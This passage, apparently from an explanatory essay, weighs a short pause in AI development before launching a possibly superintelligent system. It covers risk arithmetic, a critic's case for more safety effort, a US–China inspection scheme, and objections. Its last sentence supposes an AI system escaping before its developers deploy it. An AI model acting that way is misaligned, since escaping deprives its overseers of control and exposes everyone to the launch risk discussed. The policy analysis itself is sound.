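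A third measure is a short pause late in development, once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. Suppose that studying the system for two years would reduce the launch risk from 50% to 5%, and that each further year would cut the remaining risk by only 1%. The average living person would do best if the system were launched after those two years. So would humanity as a whole if the background risk is 0.1% a year, because waiting longer would add more background risk than the research would remove from the launch.

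The critic in the online exchange gave a practical reason for such a pause. If AI systems went from automating AI research to far surpassing humans within a few months, developers might by default have little time to check the systems and devote perhaps 7% of their effort to safety. A two-year pause could give developers several times as long to check the systems and let them devote 70% of their effort to safety. The critic would pause only if progress was that fast and the safety problem was still unsolved.

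Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres were idle.

People who think the background risk is much lower would object to launching after two years. If that risk is below about 0.05% a year, humanity's long-term prospects would be better after a longer wait, even with such slow progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would also object, since they don't expect two years of work to bring the risk from AI down to anywhere near 5%. Anyone who believes a system could escape before its developers deploy it would want the pause to begin before the system exists.
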